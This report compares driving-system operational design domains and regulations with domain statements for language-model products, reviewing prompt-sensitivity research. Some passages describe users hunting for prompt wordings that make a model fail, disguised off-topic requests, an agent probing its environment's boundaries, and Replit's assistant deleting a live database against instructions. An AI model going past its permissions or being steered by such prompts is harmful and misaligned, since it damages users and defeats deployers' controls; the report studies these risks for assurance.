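Another option is to do part of the check outside the vehicle. In the NDS Association's *NDS.Live Specification* (2026), a map-data standard for the car industry, a server evaluates the relevant conditions using infrastructure data, information from the fleet and, where needed, human supervision. It then marks each road or lane as "ALLOWED" or "PROHIBITED" for a particular driving system. The system must not switch on in a prohibited road or lane, and even in an allowed one the car must first check conditions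 with its own sensors.

Clearance can also depend on the time. In one of the association's examples, a motorway chauffeur may operate only during off-peak hours.

The server's main advantage is in forecasting, since it can have information about a closed road or a storm long before the car gets there. But the association standardises only the message. The decision behind it may come from fixed rules, an AI system or a person, so two companies could clear the same road on quite different grounds. The check described above applies when the system switches on, so developers need a further rule for a car that is already driving when the road ahead becomes prohibited.

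The connection can also fail, possibly just when conditions are unusual. The San Francisco power cut took out mobile networks along with the traffic lights. An old "ALLOWED" should therefore expire if the car can't renew it. The European Commission's 2026 rules for valet parking require any outside information the car relies on to be available and secure while the car operates. The manufacturer remains solely responsible for compliance, even if another company runs the server.

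### What the rules require

Four sets of rules show how regulators use the ODD. They differ in who has the final say over its contents.

| Rule | Who writes the domain | Who assesses it | What must happen at the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157 | The manufacturer, within fixed limits on roads and speed | A type-approval authority | The ADS asks the driver to take over and stops the car if nobody does |
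| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | The manufacturer | A type-approval authority | The ADS anticipates the exit and brings the vehicle to a safe stop |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | The government, in its authorisation of the vehicle | The Secretary of State | If the feature relies on a user, it demands a handover and deals safely with a lack of response |
| Draft UN Regulation 185 | The manufacturer | A type-approval authority | The ADS hands over to a user or falls back to a safe stop |

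UN Regulation 157 covers systems that perform the whole driving task, so Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a law firm's overview, is mistaken in grouping it with rules for driver assistance. The regulation allows the systems it covers only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. It originally limited their speed to 60 km/h, and an amendment that took effect in January 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h.

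The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) applies to vehicles that drive without a driver in a predefined area, on a fixed route between hubs, or while parking. It requires the ADS to recognise a short list of conditions:

- rain and snow
- time of day
- light intensity
- fog and mist
- road and lane markings
- road category
- geographical area, where relevant

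The list has no numerical limits and isn't meant to be complete. It leaves out wind and temperature. The manufacturer has to state the limits of the domain, list every variable that the ADS senses, and give the working range of each. An assessor can compare the domain limits with the sensed variables and ask, for example, how the vehicle would detect that a gust limit had been exceeded if nothing on board measures wind.

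When the ADS reaches a boundary of its domain, it has to perform a minimal risk manoeuvre, which ends in a stop. Read literally, this means a shuttle with a lower speed limit in the rain has to slow down before it exceeds that limit, because exceeding it would require a stop. After stopping, the vehicle may set off again only once its own checks or an operator confirm that the cause of the stop has gone.

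After a crash, the ADS must aim to stop and then to reach a minimal risk condition. This wording probably would not have prevented the Cruise vehicle from dragging the pedestrian, because it did so while pulling over to reach such a condition.

The type-approval authority checks the manufacturer's case through spot checks and tests, which must include critical scenarios such as reaching the domain's boundary. *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Reich and colleagues, 2025) describes the authority's role as judging whether the evidence is correct and complete. The authority does not redo the manufacturer's validation, and the manufacturer stays responsible for safety after approval.

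The UK Act uses the phrase "locations and circumstances" for much the same idea as the operational design domain. The government must specify these in the authorisation for each self-driving feature, which makes them part of a legal permission as well as a design document. The boundary also affects the legal liability of the person in the driving seat, who is generally immune from prosecution for how the car drives while the feature is engaged, but loses this immunity after ignoring a demand to take over for too long. The Act leaves many of the details to secondary legislation, and the government plans to bring it fully into effect in the second half of 2027.

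The newest UN rules are not yet in force. The UN's vehicle-standards forum approved them in June 2026, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported. The United Nations (2026) notified countries of draft Regulation 185 on 30 July. The draft will count as adopted and take effect six months later, at the end of January 2027, unless more than a fifth of the parties to the underlying agreement object. A parallel technical regulation gives countries such as the United States, China and Canada a template for their own laws but does not bind them.

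Inside Global Tech reports that both texts require manufacturers to show that their ADS is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a record of the UN discussions, notes that the rules rely more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and in-service monitoring than on fixed tests with pass marks.

Countries are proposing changes to the rules for the domain boundary. In October 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and a European road-safety group proposed that the ADS go straight to its fallback if there is too little time for a handover, according to a GlobalAutoRegs summary. The United Kingdom listed open questions about what a vehicle should record after it leaves its domain.

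None of the four rules requires the ISO 34503 taxonomy. UN Regulation 157 and the EU regulation are older than the standard, and the UK Act names no taxonomy. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the first version of the new UN rules did not address "ODD description taxonomy". The EU regulation does divide a domain into scenery, environmental conditions, dynamic elements and "operational constraints", which is close to ISO's top level. The Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) says in its guidance that it is important to use an appropriate taxonomy, and gives PAS 1883, AVSC's lexicon, OpenODD and ISO 34503 as examples. An authority may therefore receive one domain described in ISO's terms and another in the manufacturer's own, and has to work out whether "heavy rain" means the same in both.

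### A published domain: Mercedes Drive Pilot

Germany's vehicle authority approved Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, a motorway chauffeur system, under UN Regulation 157 in December 2021, and Mercedes began selling it there in May 2022. It could drive at up to 60 km/h in heavy traffic on suitable stretches of the country's 13,191 km of motorway.

The permit that California issued in June 2023 has a more detailed public list of limits:

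| Condition | Limit in California |
|---|---|
| Roads | Highways in named regions, and the interstate to Nevada; no city or county streets |
| Speed | Up to 40 mph (64 km/h) |
| Light | Daylight only |
| Roadworks | Excluded |
| Weather and surface | No heavy rain, heavy fog or flooded roads, and no other weather found to affect the system's performance |

Anyone can check the speed limit, but "heavy rain" has no figure, so it could mean more than 7.6 mm/h or some other threshold. The last exclusion is nearly circular, because it rules out whatever weather the system can't handle. It is sensible as an instruction to the car, but an outsider can't use it to predict whether the car will drive on a given day.

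In December 2024, the German authority approved a faster version that could drive at up to 95 km/h. Mercedes added conditions to the domain at the higher speeds, where the car had to stay in the right-hand lane behind another vehicle. The new limit was still well below the 130 km/h that the UN regulation had by then allowed for nearly two years. The regulation sets the most that a manufacturer may claim, and the manufacturer still needs evidence for whatever it claims. Going from 60 to 95 km/h makes the braking distance two and a half times as long, and by the earlier formula, the car must anticipate a planned exit from 351 m away instead of 201 m.

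### Drawing the boundary to suit the evidence

If manufacturers choose their own domains, they can leave out every condition in which their vehicle failed a test. The EU regulation makes this easier because its compulsory scenarios apply only where they are relevant to the ODD, so a smaller domain means fewer tests.

Excluding a condition from the domain is often reasonable. A shuttle that never uses motorways doesn't need to pass a motorway test. But an exclusion is a problem when the vehicle can't recognise the condition in time to avoid it. For example, a developer might exclude "pedestrians who step out from behind parked vans", but the vehicle can't know about such a pedestrian until it is too late to leave the domain safely. The requirement that the ADS recognise its conditions and anticipate exits should rule out such exclusions, if the authority enforces it.

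Narrowing the domain also changes the standard the vehicle must meet. The European Commission defines unreasonable risk by comparison with human driving in comparable services and situations within the ODD. Conditions that are easy for the vehicle are easier for human drivers too, so a manufacturer that chooses them faces a stricter benchmark.

The regulation weakens this protection by also suggesting an overall figure of one death per 10 million hours of operation, or ten per 100 million. Suppose human drivers cause three deaths per 100 million hours on dry motorways in daylight. An ADS that drives only in those conditions and causes eight would meet the suggested figure, despite causing nearly three times as many deaths per hour as human drivers. The JRC acknowledges that the figure describes the whole transport system and suggests that manufacturers could set a more suitable one. An authority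 that wants a fair comparison should insist on a figure specific to the conditions in which the ADS drives.

The best reply to the objection is to compare the ODD with the target operational domain (TOD), the conditions in which the vehicle will actually operate. ISO wants developers to do this before deployment. The comparison may show that the vehicle would often leave an ODD that looks safe on its own.

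Suppose one version of a shuttle includes rain in its domain and fails on 1 in 10,000 trips. A second version excludes rain and fails on only 1 in 100,000 of the trips that stay dry. If it starts to rain during 5% of trips, and 1% of the resulting stops go wrong, the second version's overall failure rate is

0.95 × 0.00001 + 0.05 × 0.01 ≈ 0.00051

This is about five times the first version's rate. The operator could avoid most of these exits by cancelling trips when the forecast is bad, but the city would then get a service that doesn't run on wet days, and it should know this before signing a contract.

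Type approval doesn't establish whether a vehicle suits a particular town. The EU regulation leaves member states free to regulate how these vehicles operate in traffic and in local transport services, so the authority that compares a vehicle's operational design domain with local conditions may not be the one that approved the vehicle. ISO's terms would help the two authorities compare their findings, but no rule requires them to use the same terms.

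Logs from vehicles in service can show whether the boundary works in practice. The EU regulation requires the ADS to record the time and position of every minimal risk manoeuvre and, where appropriate, the reason for it. If a fleet keeps stopping at the same junction whenever it rains, its domain doesn't fit that route. However, the regulation doesn't list leaving the domain as a separate event to record. If the ADS doesn't detect that it has left, it performs no minimal risk manoeuvre, and the log looks the same as on a normal trip.

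## Which properties of driving taxonomies would language-model inputs have to share?

A rainfall limit works in a domain statement partly because a gauge can measure rain, and partly because the amount of rain does not depend on how well the car handles it. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, responds to text instead of roads and weather. Its input, or prompt, can include the user's message, standing instructions from the company that runs the product (the deployer), attached files, and text from tools such as a web search.

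A taxonomy could sort prompts into branches much as PAS 1883 sorts roads. But it would support the same claims about testing and safety only if prompts had the eight properties that those claims rely on in driving.

| Property | What it allows in driving | Do prompts have it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can measure the attributes without relying on the system under test | An outsider can check whether the vehicle was inside its domain | Fully for length, language, file type and tools; poorly for topic and purpose |
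| 2. Boundaries are objective | Two people reach the same answer about the same situation | Partly |
| 3. The hierarchy is consistent | A claim about rainfall passes to every class of rain | Partly |
| 4. A default covers whatever the statement leaves out | An omission has a definite meaning | Fully, at least on paper |
| 5. The system behaves similarly within a bin | One test can count for a range of conditions | Often on average, but not for individual prompts |
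| 6. Conditions do not respond to the system's weaknesses | Dangerous conditions do not become more common because the vehicle fails in them | No |
| 7. Exposure is stable enough to estimate | Test results add up to a failure rate | Partly |
| 8. The system can detect an exit and fall back safely | Evidence from inside the domain is enough for most of the trip | Partly, and for some attributes better than in driving |

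Roads and weather have some of these properties only imperfectly, so the fair comparison is with driving as it is.

### Measuring a prompt

A roadside gauge can show that it was raining on the motorway, whatever the car's own sensors registered. Text can be checked more reliably than weather, because the deployer can store the exact prompt the model received, whereas rain at the car can differ from rain at the nearest gauge. A simple program can count the prompt's words, check the types of any attached files and list the tools available to the model. Language is nearly as easy to identify, except in very short or mixed-language messages.

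No instrument can measure a prompt's topic or purpose, so a person or a model has to interpret the text. For millions of prompts, the interpreter is usually another language model, which may misinterpret the same passages as the model under test. Purpose is especially hard to identify because users can hide it, and because a prompt may quote an email or web page whose purpose differs from that of the request.

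Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Same Question, Different Answers* when they tested how 13 models respond to rewording. GPT-4.1-mini, one of the models under test, wrote the rewordings and checked that they asked for the same information as the originals. As a safeguard, the researchers added a check by a different type of model and asked people to compare about 1,250 pairs of questions. Agreement ranged from 92% to 98%, depending on the dataset. An independent check of meaning is therefore possible, but it requires human readers and still leaves some cases in doubt.

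### Exact limits and vague ones

A restriction such as "up to 10,000 words, in English or French, with no attachments" is as objective as a speed limit. "No medical questions" is less objective, because people could disagree about whether a question about how much coffee to drink before a marathon is medical.

A deployer can make a vague boundary exact by replacing it with a test that a program can apply. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) needed medical cases in which the patient's gender made no difference, so they removed any case containing a word from a list of gender-specific terms. Every program that applies the list gets the same result. But the list will miss cases where gender matters and none of the words appears, such as one where the likely cause of a pain differs between men and women.

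Driving standards use rainfall rate as a proxy for the effect of rain on a sensor. Proxies of this kind work less well for text, because people can express one idea in many ways.

### Branches and defaults

In some branches of a prompt taxonomy, permitting a category would permit everything under it. A deployer who permits spreadsheets permits every listed spreadsheet format, just as a developer who permits rainfall permits cloudbursts. Topics are harder to handle this way because they overlap. A request to translate the consent form for a drug trial involves translation, law and medicine. If a domain permits translation but excludes medicine, a single tree does not determine whether the request is within the domain. Separate trees for task, topic and language would help, with a rule that a prompt must be within the domain on every tree.

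A default for unlisted attributes is easy to write. In restrictive mode, the deployer permits certain languages, file types and tools, and the software rejects everything else. Such a limit is easier to enforce in software than on the road, where a shuttle operator cannot keep snow off its route. For topics, the default depends on the quality of the labels, because a permitted topic such as "cooking" also covers unusual questions that nobody considered, much as "pedestrian" covered a person lying under a car.

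### One test for a whole bin of prompts

In driving, physics partly supports the assumption that one test can represent a whole bin, because slightly heavier rain usually obscures a camera only slightly more. Wording has no comparable scale, but researchers can test the assumption directly by rewording a question while keeping its topic, purpose, language and correct answer. If all prompts in a bin were equivalent, the result would stay the same.

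Faghih and colleagues did this with two sets of factual questions and two sets of mathematics problems. They used settings that remove most random variation from the answers. The table shows the results for GPT-4.1. The "usual result" is the most common result across all wordings of a question.

| Test | Accuracy with original wording | Accuracy of usual result | Usual result differs from original | Wordings give conflicting results |
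|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 38.3% | 38.4% | 13.9% of questions | 29.7% of questions |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 76.3% | 75.1% | 9.1% | 21.0% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 94.0% | 93.6% | 3.1% | 15.1% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 94.4% | 90.9% | 4.9% | 7.7% |

Most of the changes do not show up in the averages. On SimpleQA, accuracy moved by a tenth of a percentage point even though the result changed for about one question in seven, because gains on some questions cancelled out losses on others. Declining to answer is a separate result on the factual tests, so some conflicts are between a wrong answer and no answer. Across the 13 models, up to 47% of questions had conflicting results. Larger models and models that reasoned at length before answering were more consistent, but none was fully consistent.

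*The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026) applied a stricter criterion to eight open models, counting a problem as solved only if the model got every wording right. Phi-4 solved 93.4% of the school mathematics problems in their original wording, but only 38.2% in every wording. One problem asked for the total thickness of four books. Phi-4 solved the original and three rewordings, but when another rewording split the problem into smaller questions, its answer was that it had too little information.

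The 38.2% is less alarming than it looks, because each problem had about 20 rewordings on average. A model that failed 5% of rewordings at random would get all 20 right only 36% of the time. Thakur and colleagues used language models, with no human check, to verify that the rewordings kept the same answer. When they swapped in other models for the supporting roles, the average share of problems where a model failed at least one rewording fell from 46% to as little as 34%.

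They conclude that sensitivity to wording does not fade as models improve, because strong models lose more from rewording than they gain. But that imbalance is largely due to how little strong models can gain, since a model that already solves 93% of problems has only 7% left. Faghih and colleagues' finding that larger models are steadier is better evidence of whether sensitivity fades.

Adding blank space alone made 11.7% of correct answers wrong, and no sensible taxonomy would have an attribute for blank space. Some of these changes may have been random, because a model can respond differently to an identical prompt even on its most predictable setting, for example when the server load changes. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, found only modest consistency when they repeated the same tasks five times. When responses vary like this,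 even a bin containing a single prompt can include both passes and failures.

More detailed bins could still help, because the eight models largely agreed on which kinds of rewording did the most damage, with an average rank correlation of 0.77. Splitting a problem into smaller questions was the most damaging and made 48.9% of correct answers wrong. A taxonomy could include this kind of rewording as an attribute.

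Broad categories were less useful. Thakur and colleagues class blank space as a "structural" change and narrative style as a "linguistic" one. Structural changes tended to do more harm than linguistic ones, but narrative style turned 27.9% of correct answers wrong, more than twice as many as blank space. A developer therefore could not assume that evidence about a category applies to every type of change in it. *AgentPerturb* (2026), a study of models that carry out tasks with tools, found that sensitivity depended more on which part of the input changed than on the type of change, so its results favour a taxonomy that groups changes by the part of the input they affect.

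### How much of the effect comes from scoring?

Some of the largest reported effects come from formatting. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed only the character that separates worked examples in a prompt. They tried 30 characters on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. Scores varied by 18 to 29 percentage points in three small open models. GPT-4o scored 78.6% with "@" and 33.0% with "?", but it averaged 69.3%, so the result with "?" was far from typical. Using a Llama model nearly nine times as large did not make scores steadier.

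Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of this sensitivity comes from rigid scoring, which can mark a correct answer wrong because it is not in the expected form. They tried 12 prompt templates on a set of science questions. Under rigid scoring, the accuracy of a model called Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When another language model judged whether the answers were right, the standard deviation fell to half a point. (They also report a range of 17 points under the judge, which is impossible with so small a deviation and is probably a slip for 1.7.)

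This objection is strong against Su and colleagues' figures, which may include correct answers in an unexpected form, but weaker against Thakur and colleagues, who used a language model as the judge. Hua and colleagues also had people mark a sample of answers by hand. They found that all 12 templates gave the same result, right or wrong, for 73% of questions, and take this as evidence that templates matter little. That is reasonable for average scores. But a tester who wants one prompt to represent a bin needs consistent results on each question, and results were mixed for more than a quarter of the questions and for almost half of a set of graduate-level science questions.

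People are sensitive to wording too. Gourabathina and colleagues compared five models with physicians on three decisions: whether a patient should manage at home, see a clinician, or have a test or referral. They changed or removed the patient's gender, or made the description more colourful or more uncertain. To reduce the risk that a rewrite had changed the medical facts, they repeated the analysis using only cases where the physicians' majority advice stayed the same.

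On those cases, the physicians' accuracy rose by 0.8 percentage points, while GPT-4o's fell by 3.6 and Qwen2.5-32B's by 13.0. MedGemma-27B, which started with the lowest accuracy, lost only 1.3 points. Selecting cases in which physicians agreed with themselves makes the physicians look more consistent, so the comparison is unfair to the models. The results are still good evidence that some models' advice changed when the rewriting gave physicians no reason to change theirs. A taxonomy could include tone and gender, but its writer would first have to suspect that they affect medical advice.

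### Newer models and agents

Most of the exact figures above describe models from 2024 and 2025. Results from newer models are mixed.

*Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested language models on five legal classification tasks. With a standard prompt that included worked examples, GPT-5.4 scored between 36% and 67%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored above 87% on all five. On one of the tasks, GPT-5.4 reached 92.9% with a simpler prompt without examples. A tester who used only the standard prompt would have wrongly concluded that GPT-5.4 could not do that task. A taxonomy could at least separate prompts with examples from those without, since this property is easy to measure.

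Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models as agents that carried out tasks with tools such as a booking database. The newest were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all from spring 2026. For each task, the researchers generated five casual rewordings with typos and abbreviations, then divided accuracy on these by accuracy on the original wording. Many models remained sensitive to rewording, though the latest ones generally showed modest improvements.

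They find it surprising that the same agents coped well with technical faults. Their test triggered a fault on 20% of tool calls, but according to their pseudocode, it then retried each call up to three times with rising chances of success, so only about 2% of calls would have returned a fault to the agent. The rewordings were also not always equivalent to the original questions. One original question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, and a sample rewording reveals that the country is France and the city is Paris.

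Agents without a fixed task may be especially sensitive to how their instructions are worded. In *Read and Ignore* (2026), a small pilot of 80 runs with two models, rewording the instructions reduced the number of turns one model spent probing the boundaries of its environment from 2.7–3.7 per run to almost none. In an education scenario, the model Qwen stated that it needed an instruction in 60% of runs with the original wording, 0% with one rewording and 100% with another.

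*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) found no statistically reliable change in four models' average choices when they faced 262 reworded dilemmas, such as whether to move a dog or a watercolour out of the rain first. Changes on individual dilemmas could have cancelled out.

One successful prompt is therefore poor evidence about the rest of its bin. A tester can still draw wordings at random and apply the rule of three. If 3,000 independent prompts from a bin all succeed, the failure rate for prompts drawn in the same way is at most about 0.1%, with 95% confidence. Running 3,000 prompts costs much less than driving through 3,000 showers. The tester can then give an upper limit on the failure rate for a particular mix of wordings in the domain statement, instead of claiming that the model can handle the whole bin.

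### Users who look for failures

A weakness in a language model can change the mix of wordings it receives, whereas a car with poor cameras encounters rain no more often than one with good cameras. A user who wants the model to fail can try different wordings until one works, then share it with others.

Suppose a model fails on one in 10,000 ordinary prompts. A deployer that receives a million prompts a day would expect 100 failures a day. A determined user who tries 30,000 different prompts with the same failure rate has a 95% chance of finding at least one that fails. If people then send that prompt 10,000 times a day, and it fails every time, the daily total rises from 100 to 10,100, even though the model, its tests and the taxonomy haven't changed.

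The failure-rate formula from driving can handle any mix of conditions, but it assumes that conditions do not become more common because the system fails in them. Users who search for failures violate this assumption. Past logs are then a poor guide to exposure, because the most damaging prompt may be one that nobody had found when the deployer collected them. After the deployer fixes one weakness, these users may also move to another, so the earlier exposure figures may no longer hold.

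Average failure rates are therefore the wrong basis for claims about deliberate misuse. A deployer can instead assume that users will eventually find the failures and limit the harm they can cause, for example by restricting the model's tools. The rewording experiments don't measure the risk of deliberate misuse, because Faghih and colleagues chose natural rewordings rather than ones designed to cause failures, and Rabanser and colleagues excluded attacks.

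Many people with no bad intentions rephrase a question when they dislike the answer, and this can work well. In Thakur and colleagues' tests, the small model Mistral-7B solved 9.0% of difficult mathematics problems in their original wording, but solved 46.6% in at least one wording. Rephrasing would also help someone looking for an answer that the deployer wants to prevent.

Automated cars face adversaries too. People have put traffic cones on robotaxis' bonnets to immobilise them, and criminals can jam satellite positioning. Even ordinary drivers may cut in more often ahead of a cautious car. Attacks on language models differ mainly in scale. Someone who wants to stop a robotaxi usually has to be near it and can affect only a few vehicles at a time, whereas people can copy a prompt with almost no effort and send it from anywhere.

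### How stable is the mix of prompts?

Among ordinary users, a deployer can establish exposure to the easily measured attributes more easily than a car maker can. If it keeps complete logs, it can count how many of last month's prompts were in Spanish. A car maker has to estimate exposure to storms from weather records or wait for its fleet to encounter enough of them.

But next month's prompts may be quite different. Suppose a model fails on 1% of programming requests and 10% of legal ones. If 90% of requests concern programming and the rest concern law, its overall failure rate is

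0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.019, or 1.9%

If a large law firm signs up and legal requests rise to half the total, the rate becomes 5.5%. The mix of requests can change faster than the climate does, but the deployer could notice the change within a day and recalculate the rate, provided it can label legal requests reliably.

How often a model is exposed to particular wordings is less clear. In Thakur and colleagues' tests, rewriting a problem as program code made 41.2% of previously correct answers wrong, but that hardly matters if few people write their problems that way. They chose rewordings to suit the features of each problem, not to match how often people use them, so their figures show that bins are mixed but cannot give a failure rate in use. Wiesbrock suggests that his probabilistic models of a domain apply beyond the image-recognition systems he uses as examples. To build one for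 prompts, a developer would need to know how often people use each wording.

### Noticing an exit and stopping safely

The motorway chauffeur has to anticipate leaving its operational design domain while the car is moving. A chatbot's deployer can check the user's whole message before the model responds, and an extra second's delay rarely hurts anyone. The software can detect and reject every message that breaks limits on length, language or file type, which no car can do with rain or ice.

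A filter for topic or purpose will make mistakes. Suppose one in 1,000 prompts is outside the domain, and a filter catches 95% of these while wrongly rejecting 1% of the others. Out of 100,000 prompts, it will correctly reject 95, miss five and wrongly reject 999, so more than nine in ten rejections will be mistakes. The deployer can make the filter more lenient, but it will then miss more prompts that are outside the domain.

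Refusing to answer is a language model's nearest equivalent to a minimal risk condition. It is usually harmless, though not for someone who urgently needs medical advice. Stopping an agent after it has cancelled a customer's flight but before it has booked the replacement leaves the customer with no flight. An agent also reads new text as it works, so the deployer has to check web pages and tool results as well as the original request. A long conversation can leave the domain gradually, without any single message being clearly outside it.

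*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) proposes a separate layer that compares an agent's plan with its operational design domain (ODD). If the plan goes outside the domain, the layer cuts it back to the part that is still valid. Leaving the domain voids all later safety guarantees, even if the agent could physically carry out the task. The check may become unreliable when inputs drift from those for which developers certified the domain, and the paper treats this as an open problem.

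A model's own confidence is not a good enough warning of failure. Rabanser and colleagues asked agents to rate their confidence after each task. Recent models' ratings matched their overall success rates better than older models' ratings did. But on GAIA, a set of general research tasks, newer models were not noticeably better at distinguishing their own successes from their failures, and some were worse. A rating given after the task would also come too late to prevent harm. Thakur and colleagues measured confidence from the probabilities that models assigned to their own words, and found that rewordings still turned 18.5% of the correct answers in the most confident group into wrong ones.

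Agents may also fail to notice that something is wrong with their input. *AgentPerturb* examined 30 cases in which the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash succeeded at a task but failed after a change to its input. The agents rarely questioned the altered information and often passed errors on without checking them.

Controls outside the model are more dependable than instructions in a prompt, which work only if the model follows them. Rabanser and colleagues cite an incident in which Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions not to. If the deployer had withheld permission to delete the database, the assistant's interpretation of the instructions would have mattered much less.

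### General-purpose assistants and Level 5

Users can ask a general-purpose assistant about almost anything. It therefore resembles a Level 5 driving system, whose domain ISO (2023) calls unlimited and mostly leaves out of its taxonomy. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), the relevant context for the most advanced models will often be widespread, open-ended use by many people. If a domain has no boundary, there is no exit to detect and no natural total against which to measure coverage, although a taxonomy can still help testers organise their work.

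Comparing an assistant to a Level 5 system overstates what the assistant can do. Level 5 is a demanding claim about a system's abilities, whereas an assistant accepts every subject because its text box accepts any text, which is no evidence that it can handle them all. Level 5 also has a standard of comparison in SAE International's typically skilled driver, but no single person could be the standard for every prompt. Gourabathina and colleagues needed physicians with an average of 12 years' experience to judge medical triage, and they would have needed other experts for contracts or software.

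Deployers exclude some uses of their assistants, which is like defining a driving domain in permissive mode. But the exclusions often concern purpose, such as a ban on helping with fraud, and purpose is the hardest attribute to measure.

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) argues that the risks of general models are intractable to evaluate without an ODD, and calls for assessing each intended use separately. An airline's booking assistant that accepts two languages and can only look up and change reservations is closer to Level 4. It may run on the same model as a general-purpose assistant, so whether a driving-style taxonomy is useful depends more on the product than on the model.

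## What would a domain statement for a language-model product support?

Heidy Khlaaf calls for a separate assessment of each use of a general-purpose model in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, which she wrote for the security firm Trail of Bits in March 2023. She objects that most audits examine an AI system's general properties without specifying the conditions of use.

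Khlaaf compares this with aviation. Authorities certify a particular aircraft design against specific airworthiness requirements, and nobody certifies a "generic" vehicle for every kind of transport. She therefore proposes an operational design domain (ODD) for AI systems. Her taxonomy, modelled on NHTSA's framework for automated driving, has five categories:

| Category | Examples |
|---|---|
| Application | Law, human health, journalism |
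| Users and agents | End users, data labellers, people whose data the system uses |
| Vector | Training data, model parameters, interfaces, monitoring |
| Protected characteristics | Age, race, disability, language |
| Assets | Computing power, data, money |

An assessor chooses an application, works through the other categories and records the hazards that arise from their combinations. One of Khlaaf's sample entries is a skin-cancer classifier that misses cancers on non-white skin because its training data represented such skin poorly. She rates the hazard as "critical" and "probable". The paper does not cover how to estimate likelihood, so "probable" is a judgement rather than a measured exposure.

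The method is useful for finding hazards, but it does not produce the kind of domain statement that ISO or ASAM describes. Training data and model parameters are parts of the system, not conditions under which it operates, and none of the categories has limits that a program could check. Language is one of the easiest attributes of a prompt to measure, but it appears only as a characteristic that could expose someone to discrimination.

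Later proposals use different parts of the idea. *Trustworthiness Assurance Assessment for High Risk AI Based Systems* applies ODDs and behaviour competencies to systems the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk. Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) come closer to a domain statement for language models in *OffTopicEval*, although they call it a policy. They gave each of 21 assistants, such as a bank helper and a medical scheduler, written instructions stating its role, what it may and may not do, and a fallback response for everything else.

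### Does a general-purpose model have a domain?

The case against an ODD for general assistants is that users, not developers, decide what the product is for. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that, six months after signing up, people had tried twice as many kinds of task as in their first four weeks. This count is cumulative, so it can only rise, but a doubling still means that people found many of their uses after they had begun relying on the product. A developer's list of approved uses would either exclude much of what people do or have entries so broad that it excluded very little, such as "productivity and education", one of Khlaaf's own applications.

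Some hazards also come from the model itself, whatever the application. A model that invents sources can do so in a legal memo or a school essay, so assessing the two applications separately would mean finding the same flaw twice. Khlaaf accepts that risks can recur across applications but argues that their causes and consequences differ. An invented source might lead to a lower grade for a student or a lost court case for a client.

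Her aviation comparison suggests a blunter reply. If a developer cannot say what a system is for, that is a reason not to release it rather than a reason to stop asking for a domain. The two sides largely agree that a general assistant, as companies now sell it, has no domain narrow enough to assess, but they disagree about whether to change the product or the assessment method.

Trail of Bits argues in *ToB NTIA Comments*, a submission to a US telecommunications agency, that without legal standards, accountability practices such as audits have a meaningful impact only when they assess claims already specified. A domain statement for a narrow product can supply such claims, which is another reason to write one.

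### A retailer's support assistant

Suppose an online retailer wants an assistant that answers questions about orders. It writes the domain in restrictive mode, so anything the rules do not permit is outside:

1. The message is in English or Spanish.
2. It has at most 2,000 characters and no attachments.
3. The customer has signed in, and any order in the message belongs to that customer's account.
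4. Every request in the message concerns the status, delivery, return or refund of an order.
5. The task needs no tools except one that looks up an order and one that opens a return.
6. If the software cannot evaluate a rule, the rule counts as false.

When a message breaks a rule, the software hands the conversation to a person. The table classifies three messages from a signed-in customer who placed order 48213.

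| Message | Rule 4 | Other rules | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Where is order 48213? It was due on Tuesday." | True | True | Inside |
| "Write me a cover letter for a job at a bank." | False | True | Outside |
| "The kettle from order 48213 sparks. Can I use it until the replacement comes?" | Disputed | True | Disputed |

One reader could treat the kettle message as a delivery question, because the customer is waiting for a replacement. Another could treat it as a request for electrical safety advice, which is not on the list. Restrictive mode does not settle whether the request belongs to a listed category. The classification matters because a careless "yes" could injure someone.

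The retailer could add a rule that excludes any question about whether a product is safe to use. This would settle the kettle message, but other messages will mix topics in ways the rules do not anticipate. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) reports that such mixtures are common. One author read 400 conversations that a classifier had labelled as expressing feelings or reflections. Nearly all also contained a request, and the personal details made the request specific.

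Off-topic requests are not always malicious. *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology* (2024) distinguishes them from "jailbreaks", which seek harmful or forbidden content, and notes that a harmless-looking request can still lead an assistant to accidentally give medical or legal advice. A filter for harmful content would probably let the kettle message through.

### Can software enforce the boundary?

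Ordinary software can enforce most of these rules, but rule 4 needs a model to interpret the text. Lei and colleagues measured how well models do this from written instructions alone.

They gave each assistant 50 questions in its domain and 3,351 exam questions outside it. They then had a language model disguise the exam questions as requests in the assistant's domain, without changing what each one asked. The table shows the English results for six of the models.

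| Model | Accepted questions in its domain | Refused plain off-topic questions | Refused disguised questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% |
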